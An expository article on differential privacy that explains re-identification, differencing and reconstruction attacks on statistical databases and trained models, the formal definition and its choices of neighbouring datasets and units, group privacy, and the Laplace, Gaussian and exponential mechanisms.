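# Differential privacy: the standard for statistical databases and its use in training machine learning models

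## How published statistics can expose individuals

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change what an organisation publishes from a collection of records. Four computer scientists introduced it in 2006, in work on adding random noise to answers from databases. The US Census Bureau adopted it for the 2020 census. Machine learning researchers apply it to models trained on personal data, reasoning that a trained model is also computed from records and then released. The problem it addresses is that enough totals and averages, taken together, can reveal individual records, even though each one looks anonymous because it combines many people's data.

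A statistical database is a collection of confidential records from which the holder means to release only summary results. The holder, such as a hospital, tax office or census bureau, is trusted with the data. Analysts never see the records. They send in questions, called queries, and get answers. In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the 2006 paper that introduced differential privacy, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues distinguish the true answer to a query from the response, which is the true answer plus any random noise the holder adds. A statistical office that decides in advance which tables to publish is also answering queries, from a fixed list. A mechanism is a procedure that uses some randomness to turn a dataset into published output.

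### Why removing names fails

An older remedy was to release individual records with the names removed. In the 1990s the Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission gave researchers hospital data on state employees that still included each patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter roll for the city of Cambridge. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) reports that the roll cost twenty dollars and listed the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. Anyone with both datasets can match records on the three fields they share. By the usual account, six people in Cambridge had the same birth date as the state's governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney identified his medical records and sent them to him.

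Barth-Jones (2012) challenges this story in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*. He points out that the voter roll covered only about 55% of the city's population, so an unregistered man with the same birthday could have lived in the same ZIP code. He estimates that the match alone had a 62% chance of being right. Press reports of Weld's collapse at a graduation ceremony, which gave the hospital and the date, made it certain. Barth-Jones also cites a later estimate that birth date, sex and ZIP code single out 63% of Americans, compared with Sweeney's 87%.

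This is a fair correction to claims about how easily a stranger could identify any given person, but removing names is still not a reliable protection. Newspaper reports are outside information, just as voter rolls are, and a data holder who removes names cannot know what outside information someone will combine with the data, now or in ten years.

### Two totals that give away one person

Publishing only counts, with no individual records, can still reveal facts about one person. *What is Aggregate?* (2021), a course chapter built on teaching material by Jonathan Ullman and Adam Smith, gives the example of an employer that can query its health insurer for totals. The employer learns that 417 employees who joined the company before 10 December 2020 have lupus, and that 418 who joined before 11 December have it. If only one person started work on the 10th, the employer now knows that this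 person has lupus.

In a differencing attack, someone compares two counts that differ by one person to learn about that person. A rule against publishing small counts does not prevent this when both counts are large. The attacker may not need to devise any queries, since an insurer that publishes a running total routinely releases such pairs. Dwork observes in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that encryption does not help either, because the leak comes from the database working correctly. The data holder could compare each new query with all the earlier ones and refuse the dangerous ones, but Dwork notes that this check is computationally infeasible in general and that a refusal can itself reveal information.

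Adding random noise to every answer can hide a difference of one between two totals, but not if the data holder draws fresh noise each time. If the errors are typically around 10, the employer can ask each question 10,000 times and average the answers, which shrinks the typical error to 0.1 and reveals the difference. Storing the first answer and repeating it doesn't work either, because the same question can be worded in endless ways, and in a rich enough query language no program can always recognise that two wordings are equivalent.

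### Solving for the records

Differencing needs a well-chosen pair of questions. A reconstruction attack is more general. The attacker treats every published figure as an equation about the unknown records and solves the equations. The same course chapter has a toy census block with three men, whose ages could form any of 317,750 combinations. If the published median age is 30 and the mean is 34, only 31 combinations remain, because the man in the middle must be 30 and the other two ages must add up to 72. If the published figures also show that two of the three men are Black and that their mean age is 28, the three ages must be 26, 30 and 46. The Census Bureau ran a reconstruction of this kind against its own 2010 tables.

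Those figures were exact. *Revealing information while preserving privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) analyzes what happens when every answer is noisy. It reduces the database to n people with one secret bit each, such as 1 for having a disease and 0 for not having it. The attacker picks any subset of the people and asks how many ones it contains. The answer is off by at most E.

In a four-person example of the attack, Ann and Cal have the disease, and Ben and Dee do not. The data holder adds 0.5 to each count or subtracts 0.5 from it, so a published 1.5 could mean one or two. The attacker asks how many people in each of the six possible pairs have the disease.

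| Pair | True count | Published answer | What the attacker can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Cal | 2 | 1.5 | at least one has it |
| Ben, Dee | 0 | 0.5 | at most one has it |
| Ann, Ben | 1 | 1.5 | at least one has it |
| Cal, Dee | 1 | 1.5 | at least one has it |
| Ann, Dee | 1 | 0.5 | at most one has it |
| Ben, Cal | 1 | 0.5 | at most one has it |

Combining the rows reveals everyone's status, although no single row is enough to settle anyone's. If Ann did not have the disease, Ben and Cal would both have to have it, which the last row rules out. So Ann has it. It follows that Dee does not, so Cal does, and so Ben does not. Although every published answer was wrong, exactly one of the sixteen possible databases fits, and it is the true one.

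The attacker was lucky to be left with only one candidate, because other draws of the noise would have left several. Dinur and Nissim's theorem limits how far such candidates can be from the true database. If the attacker has asked about every possible subset, any database that fits all the answers to within E differs from the true one in at most 4E places.

The attacker does not know which people have a true bit of 0, but has asked about every subset, including the one made up of exactly those people. The true count for that subset is 0, so the answer was at most E. Any candidate database that fits this answer to within E therefore has at most 2E ones in the subset. By the same reasoning, it has at most 2E zeros among the people whose true bit is 1, so it gets at most 4E bits wrong in total.

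With four people and E at one half, the bound permits two mistakes, which is no better than guessing. In a larger database, the bound can guarantee much better than guessing. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which answers with an error of 5% of n still let an attacker recover 80% of the secret bits.

A database of n people has 2ⁿ subsets, too many to ask about even when n is a hundred. Dinur and Nissim therefore proved a version for an attacker with limited time, who asks about randomly chosen subsets. The attacker needs about n(log n)² questions in the original result and a fixed multiple of n in later ones. This version requires more accurate answers, with noise well below the square root of n.

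The square root comes from the way errors partly cancel. Suppose a candidate database has m wrong bits. A random subset includes about half of them. Some raise the candidate's count and others lower it, and as with heads and tails in a run of coin flips, the difference is typically of order √m or more. If the noise is much smaller than that, a random question has a decent chance of ruling out the candidate. In the course chapter's version, each question has at least a one in ten chance of ruling out a candidate with more than 256E² wrong bits, so such a candidate survives 20n questions with probability below 2⁻²ⁿ. There are only 2ⁿ candidates, so almost certainly every one that remains has at most 256E² wrong bits.

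For a database of a million records, with every answer within 10 of the truth, that formula means an attacker who asks 20 million questions gets at most 25,600 bits wrong and so recovers more than 97% of them. An error of 10 is very small for counts in the hundreds of thousands. The attacker also doesn't have to search through all the candidates. Letting each bit take any value between 0 and 1 turns the search into a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly, and rounding the solution gives nearly the same accuracy.

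The threshold is a problem for statisticians because √n is also roughly the size of sampling error. If analysts draw n people at random from a large population, the number with some trait will vary by about that much from one sample to the next. Ideally, the noise added for privacy would be smaller than the sampling error, but noise that small cannot protect privacy if enough questions are answered.

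*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) objects that the theory assumes noise with a strict ceiling and that several databases, sometimes a great many, can fit the same published figures. The ceiling matters less than it seems, because Dwork reports a stronger result in which the attack succeeds even when more than a fifth of the answers are wildly wrong, provided the rest are accurate. The second objection is right when there are few figures, as with the 31 sets of ages. But the theorem concerns what happens as the number of answers grows, and past a certain point every database that fits is close to the real one.

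Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim showed that a reconstruction attack could work on a real system. They tested Diffix, a commercial query system that added noise to its answers and restricted what users could ask. Diffix added more noise for every condition in a query, so listing a random subset person by person was useless. Instead, they selected each subset with a single arithmetical condition on the client number, which held for about half the clients in no obvious pattern. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes 3,500 queries against a range containing 73 clients. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) reports that they recovered the loan status of all 455 clients in four such ranges without a mistake. The vendor tightened the query language, but in 2020 another team got around the new restrictions and was right more than 95% of the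 time.

A data holder cannot safely release exact, or even very accurate, answers to every question. Nor can it safely release the all-purpose "noisy table" that, Dwork says, research statisticians often request so that they can later compute whatever they turn out to need. Because nobody knows in advance which questions will matter, the table would have to be accurate enough to answer all of them, and an attacker could compute all those answers too. The holder therefore has to give fewer answers or noisier ones. This can work well. Dwork and Nissim argued in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that as databases grow, a limit of fewer queries than records becomes realistic, and that under such a limit, noise smaller than the sampling error can be enough to protect privacy.

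Preventing reconstruction of a database does not ensure protection for everyone in it. Suppose the data holder discards a random half of the records and computes every answer from the other half. No attacker can recover the discarded data, and most counts stay usable, but the answers can completely expose everyone in the retained half. Protecting each person requires a separate definition of privacy, which a list of failed attacks does not provide.

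### A trained model as a published result

People use records to train machine learning models as well as to compute counts and averages. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets those numbers from data. Each record used is a training example. The loss measures how far the model's prediction for an example is from the recorded outcome, and training adjusts the parameters to make the total loss small. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. At each step, the training program computes the gradient and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

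For simple models the link with subset counts is exact. Dwork, Smith and colleagues, in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, include the coefficients of a logistic regression among the releases open to reconstruction. Say a hospital fits such a model to predict a secret bit sᵢ, whether patient i has a disease, from public yes-or-no attributes xᵢ such as being a smoker, and then publishes the parameters. The model gives patient i a probability pᵢ of having the disease, and the gradient of the loss for that patient is (pᵢ − sᵢ)xᵢ. When training has reached the bottom of the slope, these gradients add up to zero over all patients, so

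Σ sᵢxᵢ = Σ pᵢxᵢ.

An attacker who knows the public attributes can compute the right-hand side from the published parameters. This gives the left-hand side, which is the number of patients with each attribute who have the disease. Publishing twenty parameters therefore amounts to answering twenty subset queries without noise. Twenty answers about thousands of patients are far too few for reconstruction, but they count toward the same limit as any other answers.

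Larger models do not yield such simple equations, and their training rarely reaches the minimum of the loss. To save time, the program computes each step's gradient from a batch, a small group of examples from the dataset. In a language model, the examples are stretches of text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the loss is high when it gave the actual next token a low probability. A company that releases such a model may be publishing billions of parameters, all computed from the training text.

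## The definition and the choice of neighbouring datasets

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces a result from confidential records, not of the result itself, so one definition can cover a hospital's count, a regression coefficient and a language model's parameters. If a hospital publishes the figure 418, for example, it may have counted exactly or added noise to a true count of 412. These two procedures differ in how much a change to one patient's record would change the probability of publishing 418, and differential privacy limits that change.

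### The inequality

In Definition 1 of their 2006 paper, Dwork and colleagues treat a database x as a list of n entries. A second database x′ has the same length and differs from x in one entry. An adversary A, meaning anyone who sends queries to the mechanism, ends up with a transcript t of the questions and answers. The authors call a mechanism ε-indistinguishable if, for every such pair of databases, every adversary and every transcript,

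|ln( Pr[T_A(x) = t] / Pr[T_A(x′) = t] )| ≤ ε.

T_A(x) is the transcript that A obtains when the data are x, and it is random because the mechanism uses random numbers. The absolute value of the natural logarithm, ln, of the ratio of the two probabilities can be at most ε, so the ratio must lie between e^−ε and e^ε, where e is about 2.718. At ε = 0.1, no transcript can be more than about 10.5% more likely under one database than under the other. The ratio can be as high as 2.7 at ε = 1, 148 at ε = 5 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. The paper calls ε the leakage and leaves its value to policy.

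Researchers now usually write the condition as

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

M is the mechanism and M(x) is its output on the dataset x. S is any set of possible outputs, such as all published counts above 400. The inequality must hold for every S and every pair of neighbouring datasets, meaning datasets that differ in one unit. It must also hold with x and x′ swapped, so it needs no absolute value. The last term, δ, is a small amount by which the probability on the left may exceed the ε limit. The guarantee is called pure differential privacy when δ = 0 and approximate differential privacy when δ is positive.

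The δ is slightly older than the name "differential privacy". Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2006) added it in *Our Data, Ourselves* so that the definition could cover noise from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and called the result "δ-approximate ε-indistinguishability". They presented the paper at a cryptography conference that ended on 1 June. Michael Schroeder suggested the name, and Dwork (2006) first used it that July in *Differential Privacy*.

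Exact counts do not satisfy the definition. The insurer that reported 418 employees with lupus would have reported 417 if one of them had not had the disease, so the output 418 has probability one under one database and zero under its neighbour. No finite ε allows that ratio. In a later journal version of the 2006 paper, Dwork and colleagues point out that every mechanism without randomness fails in the same way, unless it publishes the same output whatever the data.

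Randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, satisfies differential privacy. Each person answers a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and falsely with probability 1/4. If two databases differ only in Ann's true answer, everyone else's responses are equally likely under both, so their probabilities cancel in the ratio. Ann says yes with probability 3/4 if her true answer is yes and 1/4 if it is no. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.10. The analyst can still estimate how many people's true answer is yes. If 40% of a large sample say yes, the true share is about 30%, because 3/4 of 30% plus 1/4 of 70% is 40%.

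All the probabilities in this calculation come from the mechanism's random choices. Nobody had to estimate how likely Ann was to have a yes in her record, or how plausible either database was. The inequality has to hold even for pairs of datasets that no hospital would collect.

### Why the definition uses a ratio

In most of cryptography, a weaker test based on statistical distance is enough. Statistical distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outputs. Dwork and colleagues class it as an average-case measure and reject it with a counterexample. A mechanism picks one of the n people in a database at random and publishes that person's position and full record. If two databases differ only in Ann's record, the outputs can differ only when the mechanism picks Ann, which happens with probability 1/n. For a million patients, the statistical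 distance is one in a million, but every run publishes some patient's full record.

Bounding the ratio of probabilities rules this out. The output "Ann, has lupus" has probability 1/n if her record lists lupus and zero if it doesn't, so the ratio can have a zero denominator and the mechanism fails the definition, however rare that output is.

*The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) shows that no limit on statistical distance, even one much smaller than 1/n, both protects individuals and allows useful statistics. If the limit is 1/(2n) or lower, changing one record moves the output probabilities by at most 1/(2n). Changing at most n records, one at a time, turns any database into any other of the same size, so the output probabilities for the real data and a table of zeros differ by at most 1/2. In effect, at least half the time the answer has nothing to do with the data. If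 the limit is 1/(2n) or higher, a mechanism may toss a coin and publish a random person's record whenever it lands heads.

Limiting the ratio avoids this problem because the small factors multiply as more records change. At ε = 0.1, changing one record can alter the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^0.1 (about 1.1), but changing a thousand records can alter it by a factor of up to e^100. The mechanism can therefore still respond to real differences between populations.

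Whether to accept such a mechanism is also a moral judgement. Dwork and colleagues use the term "lottery" philosophy for sacrificing a few people on every run because each person's risk is small, and they find it unpalatable. Someone content with a one-in-a-million risk could disagree. But it would be hard to call the random-record mechanism a privacy system when a hospital that ran it daily would publish 365 full records a year.

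### What a badly chosen δ permits

The δ term reintroduces statistical distance, because when ε = 0 the inequality holds exactly when the statistical distance between the output distributions on neighbouring datasets is at most δ. The random-record mechanism therefore satisfies the modern definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. A hospital with a million patients could advertise ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001, which looks close to perfect, and still expose a patient every time it used the mechanism.

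How small δ needs to be depends on the number of people in the database. A mechanism that publishes each record independently with probability δ satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With a million records, it exposes ten people on average if δ = 10⁻⁵, and has about a one in a thousand chance of exposing anyone if δ = 10⁻⁹. Another mechanism with the same parameters publishes the whole database with probability δ and nothing otherwise. Vadhan therefore treats δ as an upper limit on the probability of catastrophic failure and insists that it shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the number of records n grows.

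Real mechanisms with a positive δ rarely behave like this. With Gaussian noise, a few unlikely outputs exceed the e^ε factor, most of them only slightly. But a small excess and a full exposure can have the same δ, so a reader can't tell from the published ε and δ which one to worry about. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) proposes a variant meant to be easier to interpret, called "probabilistically-bounded differential privacy".

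The allowance δ also explains why the modern definition refers to sets of outputs, while Definition 1 referred to single transcripts. Suppose a mechanism publishes the entire database together with a random whole number between one and a million. Each possible output then has a probability of one in a million, so if δ is also one in a million, every output passes the test on its own. But the set of all outputs containing the true database fails, because it has probability one under that database and zero under its neighbour. When δ is zero, checking each output is enough for mechanisms whose possible outputs can be listed, because the probability of a set is the sum of its members' probabilities.

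### Replacing, removing or blanking out a record

To apply the definition, we must decide what it means for two datasets to differ in one unit. In 2006 Dwork and colleagues defined neighbouring datasets as datasets of the same size n that differ in one entry. Their later version adds or removes an entry, so the sizes differ. Many researchers who train models use a third convention, replacing one record with a blank that contributes nothing to any sum but still counts towards n.

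A histogram, which counts the records in each group, shows why the choice of neighbouring datasets matters. For example, a clinic with 100 patients might publish the number in each blood group.

| Dataset | A | B | AB | O | Total change in the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 10 | 5 | 45 | |
| An A patient replaced by an O patient | 39 | 10 | 5 | 46 | 2 |
| An A patient removed | 39 | 10 | 5 | 45 | 1 |
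| An A patient's record blanked out | 39 | 10 | 5 | 45 | 1 |

For a standard noise mechanism, the noise needed at a given ε is proportional to the sensitivity, the largest change that one unit can cause in the result. The clinic could add the same noise to the same table and report ε = 1 if neighbours differ by a removal, or ε = 2 if they differ by a replacement, though the patients' data would be equally exposed. Both definitions have been in use since the field began. Dwork and colleagues gave a histogram a sensitivity of 2 in their first paper, which is correct for replacement, and a few months later Dwork gave it a sensitivity of 1, which is correct for removal.

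Replacing a record is the same as removing one and adding another, and each step can multiply a probability by at most e^ε. So a mechanism with a given ε for adding or removing a record has at most 2ε for replacing one. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) warns readers who compare published values that a replacement guarantee is roughly twice as strong at the same ε.

*Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand* (2025) notes that a privacy guarantee under replacement cannot generally be converted into one under removal. For example, randomised response publishes one answer per person, so the length of the list reveals n. A survey of 101 people cannot produce a list of 100 answers, so the ratio of probabilities between a 100-person survey and a 101-person survey is infinite for any such list. The survey that has ε = 1.10 under replacement therefore has no finite ε under removal.

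*Differentially Private Multi-Sampling from Distributions* (2024) prefers replacement because a guarantee about adding or removing people implicitly assumes that the size of the dataset is not public. Vadhan thinks the difference is minor, because the size is itself a count and the holder can publish a noisy estimate of it. That works for a new system, but it is less help to a clinic whose annual report already states the exact number of patients.

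The better choice depends on what needs hiding. For a register of people with HIV, being on the list is the secret, so removal is the natural comparison. Everyone knows that a company's payroll includes its staff, so the secret is the salary and replacement makes more sense. For people deciding whether to let a developer train on their data, *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) describes adding or removing records as the natural choice, because it compares a model trained with their data to one trained without it.

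Yet the same work uses blanking out for training. A training step often averages the contributions of many examples. Removing an example changes both the sum and the number it is divided by, while blanking it out changes only the sum. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) describes the blank as a "ghost" record, for which every query returns zero. Privacy calculations for removal and for this kind of blank give the same result, so researchers can compare ε values between the two fairly safely.

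The difference between removal and replacement matters in practice in machine learning. In standard private training, each example contributes a list of numbers to a step. This list is treated as a vector, an arrow whose length is at most C. Removing the example changes the sum by at most C, but replacing it with one whose vector points the opposite way can change the sum by 2C. In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) built attacks around such pairs. They trained models repeatedly, flipping a coin each time to decide whether to include a target record or its replacement. An attacker then tried to tell from the results which record had been used. In most of the set-ups the attacker saw only the final model, and in some the replacement was an ordinary record or the target with a different label.

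The attacker's success rate gives a lower limit on the true ε. Pradhan and colleagues found leakage above the ε calculated for adding or removing a record, but consistent with the ε calculated for replacing one. Most software libraries for private training, including the widely used Opacus, report the add-or-remove figure. That figure is correct for its own definition, but a hospital that trains on scans of known patients and wants to hide their diagnoses needs the replacement ε.

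### The unit of privacy

So far, one record has stood for one person. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) calls this a very common assumption, often unstated, and notes that the data holder has to enforce it. Many databases hold one row per event. If a hospital stores one row per visit and its software treats each row as the unit, the guarantee covers a single visit. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this *event-level privacy*, where neighbouring databases differ in one event, such as a single transaction.

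Suppose ε is 0.1 per visit. A patient who comes once a year has an ε of 0.1. A dialysis patient who comes three times a week makes about 150 visits a year, and the only general limit for that patient is an ε of 15, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of more than three million. The people with the most medical history therefore get the weakest protection, and they may well care most about privacy.

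To protect patients, the hospital has to treat all of a patient's rows as one unit and limit how many it uses. If it keeps at most ten visits per patient, removing a patient changes the total number of visits by no more than ten. This requires more noise or a larger ε than protecting single visits, and the cap causes the hospital to undercount visits by patients who come often. A lower cap reduces the noise but increases the undercount.

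OpenDP's *The Local Model*, a guide from an open-source software project, gives a similar example using taxi trips. If one person may take up to ten trips, a trip-level guarantee needs a tenth of the noise that a person-level guarantee needs at the same ε. The trip-level guarantee hides whether any single trip took place but may reveal roughly how many trips a person took. Companies often choose a user account rather than a person as the unit, so someone who opens a new account for every trip gets only trip-level protection.

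A person is sometimes too small a unit of protection. A landlord who learns that someone at an address has tuberculosis may not care which member of the family it is. With a person-level ε of 0.5, a household of four has a combined limit of 2, so the probability of an output can change by a factor of up to 7.4 when all four records change. Making the household the unit fixes this, but someone then has to define a household. A child who lives with each of two separated parents may appear in two households' records, in which case a guarantee of ε per household gives that child only 2ε. Treating a student residence with 300 rooms as one household could require enormous noise.

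Networks have no obvious equivalent of a row, so the unit can be either one link, such as a friendship or a phone call between two people, or one member together with all of that member's links. In a network of 1,000 people, removing a link changes the number of links by one, while removing a member can change it by up to 999. Link-level protection therefore gives much more accurate statistics, and it may suit someone who wants to hide one call. It gives almost no protection to a journalist who wants to hide many sources. If the journalist has 300 contacts and ε is 0.1 per link, the combined ε is 30, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about ten trillion.

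There are many intermediate choices. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a PhD thesis that surveys them, describes one that protects all of a member's outgoing links, which would hide whom someone follows but not who follows them. Another hides whether a person ever visited a website, but not the number of visits. Others protect one field of a record, or all events within a limited window of time. The choice is harder for text, because a fact can be spread over several documents and one document can concern several people.

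All these versions can use the same inequality and the same symbol ε. Readers can compare two published values of ε only if they know what the unit is in each case and whether neighbouring datasets differ by replacing, removing or blanking out that unit.

### Protection for several units at once

The limits for the dialysis patient and the household follow from a property called group privacy. Suppose datasets x₀ and x_k differ in k units. Change one unit at a time to get a chain x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_k, in which each dataset is a neighbour of the next. The definition applies to the first pair:

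Pr[M(x₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x₁) ∈ S] + δ.

It also applies to x₁ and x₂, so the probability on the right is at most e^ε · Pr[M(x₂) ∈ S] + δ. Substituting this gives

Pr[M(x₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(x₂) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε)δ.

The new δ joins the old one, but only after multiplication by e^ε. After k steps,

Pr[M(x₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(x_k) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))δ.

So the group's ε is k times the individual ε. The bracket has k terms, each at most e^((k−1)ε), so the group's δ is at most k·e^((k−1)ε) times the individual δ. Vadhan (2017) acknowledges in *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* that several results in his tutorial omitted this factor of k.

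The allowance grows much faster than ε does. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for one unit, summing the terms exactly gives these limits:

| Units changed | Group ε | Largest factor e^(kε) | Group δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.000001 |
| 4 | 4 | 55 | 0.00003 |
| 10 | 10 | 22,026 | 0.013 |
| 15 | 15 | 3.3 million | 1.9 |

At fifteen units the allowance exceeds one. Since no probability can be larger than one, the inequality now holds for every mechanism, including one that publishes the whole database. The guarantee of pure differential privacy, where δ = 0, never becomes empty in this way. An output that is possible under one dataset remains possible under every dataset connected to it by a chain of neighbours, although the factor by which its probability may differ soon becomes too large to offer much protection.

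The case k = 2 converts a guarantee for adding or removing a record into one for replacing a record. If the first has parameters ε and δ, the second has at most 2ε and (1 + e^ε)δ. A model with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ would then have ε = 16 and δ of about 0.03, which is a poor guarantee. Because the conversion holds for any mechanism, it has to allow for the worst one. Pradhan and colleagues show that it is too pessimistic for standard private training, where calculating the guarantee directly for replacement gives a tighter limit. Likewise, the dialysis patient's 15 is an upper bound derived from the visit-level guarantee, and the actual leakage may be smaller.

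To guarantee a given ε for groups of k, a data holder can run the mechanism with ε/k. A pure guarantee of ε = 1 for households of four requires an individual ε of 0.25, which usually means four times as much noise. Protecting ever larger groups this way eventually makes the published statistics useless. Dwork expected the limits to "disintegrate with increasing group size", because statistics are supposed to reveal facts about large groups. If a small ε covered changes to every record at once, the mechanism would give nearly the same answers about a healthy town as about one with an epidemic.

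## Adding noise and keeping a privacy budget

After choosing ε and defining neighbouring datasets, a data holder needs a mechanism that meets the definition of differential privacy. The simplest one computes the true answer and adds a random number. The right amount of noise depends on the question, because one patient can change a count of patients by only one but a hospital's total billing by as much as the largest bill.

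### Noise in proportion to sensitivity

Suppose a query f returns d numbers, f₁ to f_d. Dwork and colleagues define its L1 sensitivity, S(f), as the largest value that

|f₁(x) − f₁(x′)| + … + |f_d(x) − f_d(x′)|

can take for any neighbouring datasets x and x′. A single count has a sensitivity of 1. The figure depends on the query and on the choice of neighbours but not on the actual records, so the holder can publish it safely.

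The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its density at y is proportional to e^(−|y|/b), where b is called the scale. Setting b = S(f)/ε is enough for ε-differential privacy, and the proof is short. For a query that returns one number, compare how likely the published value t is under two neighbouring datasets:

Pr[M(x) = t] / Pr[M(x′) = t] = e^((|t − f(x′)| − |t − f(x)|)/b) ≤ e^(|f(x) − f(x′)|/b) ≤ e^(S(f)/b) = e^ε.

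The first inequality holds because moving the true answer by some distance can't change its distance from t by more than that. (Strictly, these are probability densities, since t can be any real number.) If a query returns several numbers, the holder adds independent noise to each one. The ratios then multiply, so the distances in the exponent add up, to at most S(f).

Suppose a health department counts people with diabetes and uses ε = 0.5. The sensitivity is 1, so the noise has scale 2 and a standard deviation of √2 times that, or about 2.8. In 2006 Dwork and colleagues loosely gave the scale as the standard deviation, but their journal version corrects this. The chance that the noise is larger than t in either direction is e^(−t/2), which drops to 5% just below t = 6, so the published count is within 6 of the true count in 95% of releases.

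This calculation does not depend on the number of people. In a town of 100, an error of 6 is six percentage points, and the true count behind a published figure of 8 cases could easily be 3 or 13. In a state of 10 million, the same error is 0.00006 of a percentage point, which is too small to matter in epidemiology.

Sums of money need a cap on each person's amount, because a sum has no finite sensitivity if one amount could be any size. A company with 1,000 employees might count every salary above $200,000 as $200,000. At ε = 0.5, the noise added to the total then has a scale of $400,000. If the number of employees is public, the published average is within about $1,200 of the capped average in 95% of releases. The cap lowers the average if anyone earns more than $200,000, so the company has to balance that distortion against the extra noise a higher cap would require.

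A complicated calculation can still have low sensitivity. Dwork and colleagues give the example of the number of links that would have to change before a social network fell into separate pieces. Changing one link alters this number by at most one, so the holder can publish it with the same noise as a simple count.

The median is simple to calculate but has very high sensitivity. In a dataset of 101 people whose incomes must lie between zero and $1 million, the median is zero if 51 people earn nothing and 50 earn $1 million. Replacing one person who earns nothing with someone who earns $1 million would raise the median to $1 million. The sensitivity is therefore $1 million, and noise on that scale makes the answer useless even for ordinary datasets in which no single person could change the median by more than a few dollars.

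Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith show in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* that fitting the noise to the dataset at hand can leak information through the amount of noise added. If 52 people earn nothing and 49 earn a million, replacing any one person leaves the median unchanged, so the holder would add no noise and publish exactly zero. If 51 earn nothing and 50 earn a million, one replacement can move the median to a million, so the holder would add a lot of noise. An attacker who sees any figure other than zero can rule out the first dataset. Nissim and colleagues instead use an upper limit on the possible change that varies by only a small factor between neighbouring datasets. The smallest such limit, which they call "smooth sensitivity", allows much less noise on typical data.

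### Gaussian noise for many answers

Laplace noise must be larger when one person affects many answers, because it scales with L1 sensitivity, the largest total change one person can cause. If a hospital publishes 100 counts of conditions among the same patients, a patient with every condition changes each count by one, so the L1 sensitivity is 100. Gaussian noise scales with L2 sensitivity, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is only 10 here. Smith (2025), in *Advanced Composition*, gives the standard deviation of the noise as the L2 sensitivity times √(2 ln(1/δ))/ε, a formula suited to small values of ε.

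The table compares the two kinds of noise at ε = 1, with δ = 10⁻⁶ for the Gaussian.

| Counts published | L1 sensitivity | L2 sensitivity | Laplace standard deviation | Gaussian standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 141 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 14,142 | 526 |

At this δ, Laplace noise is better for up to 13 counts and Gaussian noise is better for 14 or more. Gaussian noise always requires a positive δ. Its density drops by a larger factor with each step away from the centre, so the ratio between the output densities for neighbouring datasets has no upper limit, and δ has to cover the extreme outputs where the ratio is too large.

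The savings in the table apply when one person can appear in every count. In a histogram, each person falls into only one group, so both sensitivities stay small however many groups there are. A health department can therefore publish a count for every county, adding the same amount of noise to each as it would to a single count, as long as nobody belongs to two counties.

### Choosing an option

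Some answers are not numbers. A planner who has to name the site for a new clinic can't publish "site B plus 2.8". The exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007, picks an option at random but favours the good ones. The data holder gives each option r a score q(x, r) computed from the data, and works out Δ, the most that one unit can change any score. It then chooses r with probability proportional to

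e^(ε·q(x, r)/(2Δ)).

Suppose 30 residents prefer site A, 25 prefer B and 8 prefer C, and the planner uses ε = 0.5. One person changes a score by at most 1, so each vote multiplies a site's weight by e^0.25. The mechanism picks A about 77% of the time, B about 22% and C about 0.3%. With ten times as many votes in the same proportions, it would almost always pick A.

The formula includes a 2 because changing one record can affect an option's probability in two ways. It can change the option's own weight by a factor of e^(ε/2), and it can change the total weight, by which the holder divides, by another factor of e^(ε/2), for a combined factor of e^ε.

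Dwork and colleagues had already used the idea in 2006 for outputs whose distance from the true answer can be measured, with closer outputs meant to be more likely. Their formula is missing a minus sign, so as printed it makes the outputs furthest from the true answer the most likely.

The exponential mechanism is another way to publish a median. The holder can score each possible income by how many records would have to change to make it the median, where fewer changes give a higher score. Replacing one record changes that number by at most one, even in the dataset where 51 people earn nothing and 50 earn a million.

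### Working with results after publication

Noise can produce impossible figures, such as a village with −2 cases of tuberculosis. The health department may replace −2 with zero before publishing, and it may also round the noisy counts, chart them or fit a model to them. None of this increases ε. This property, called post-processing, applies to an attacker's calculations as well as the department's.

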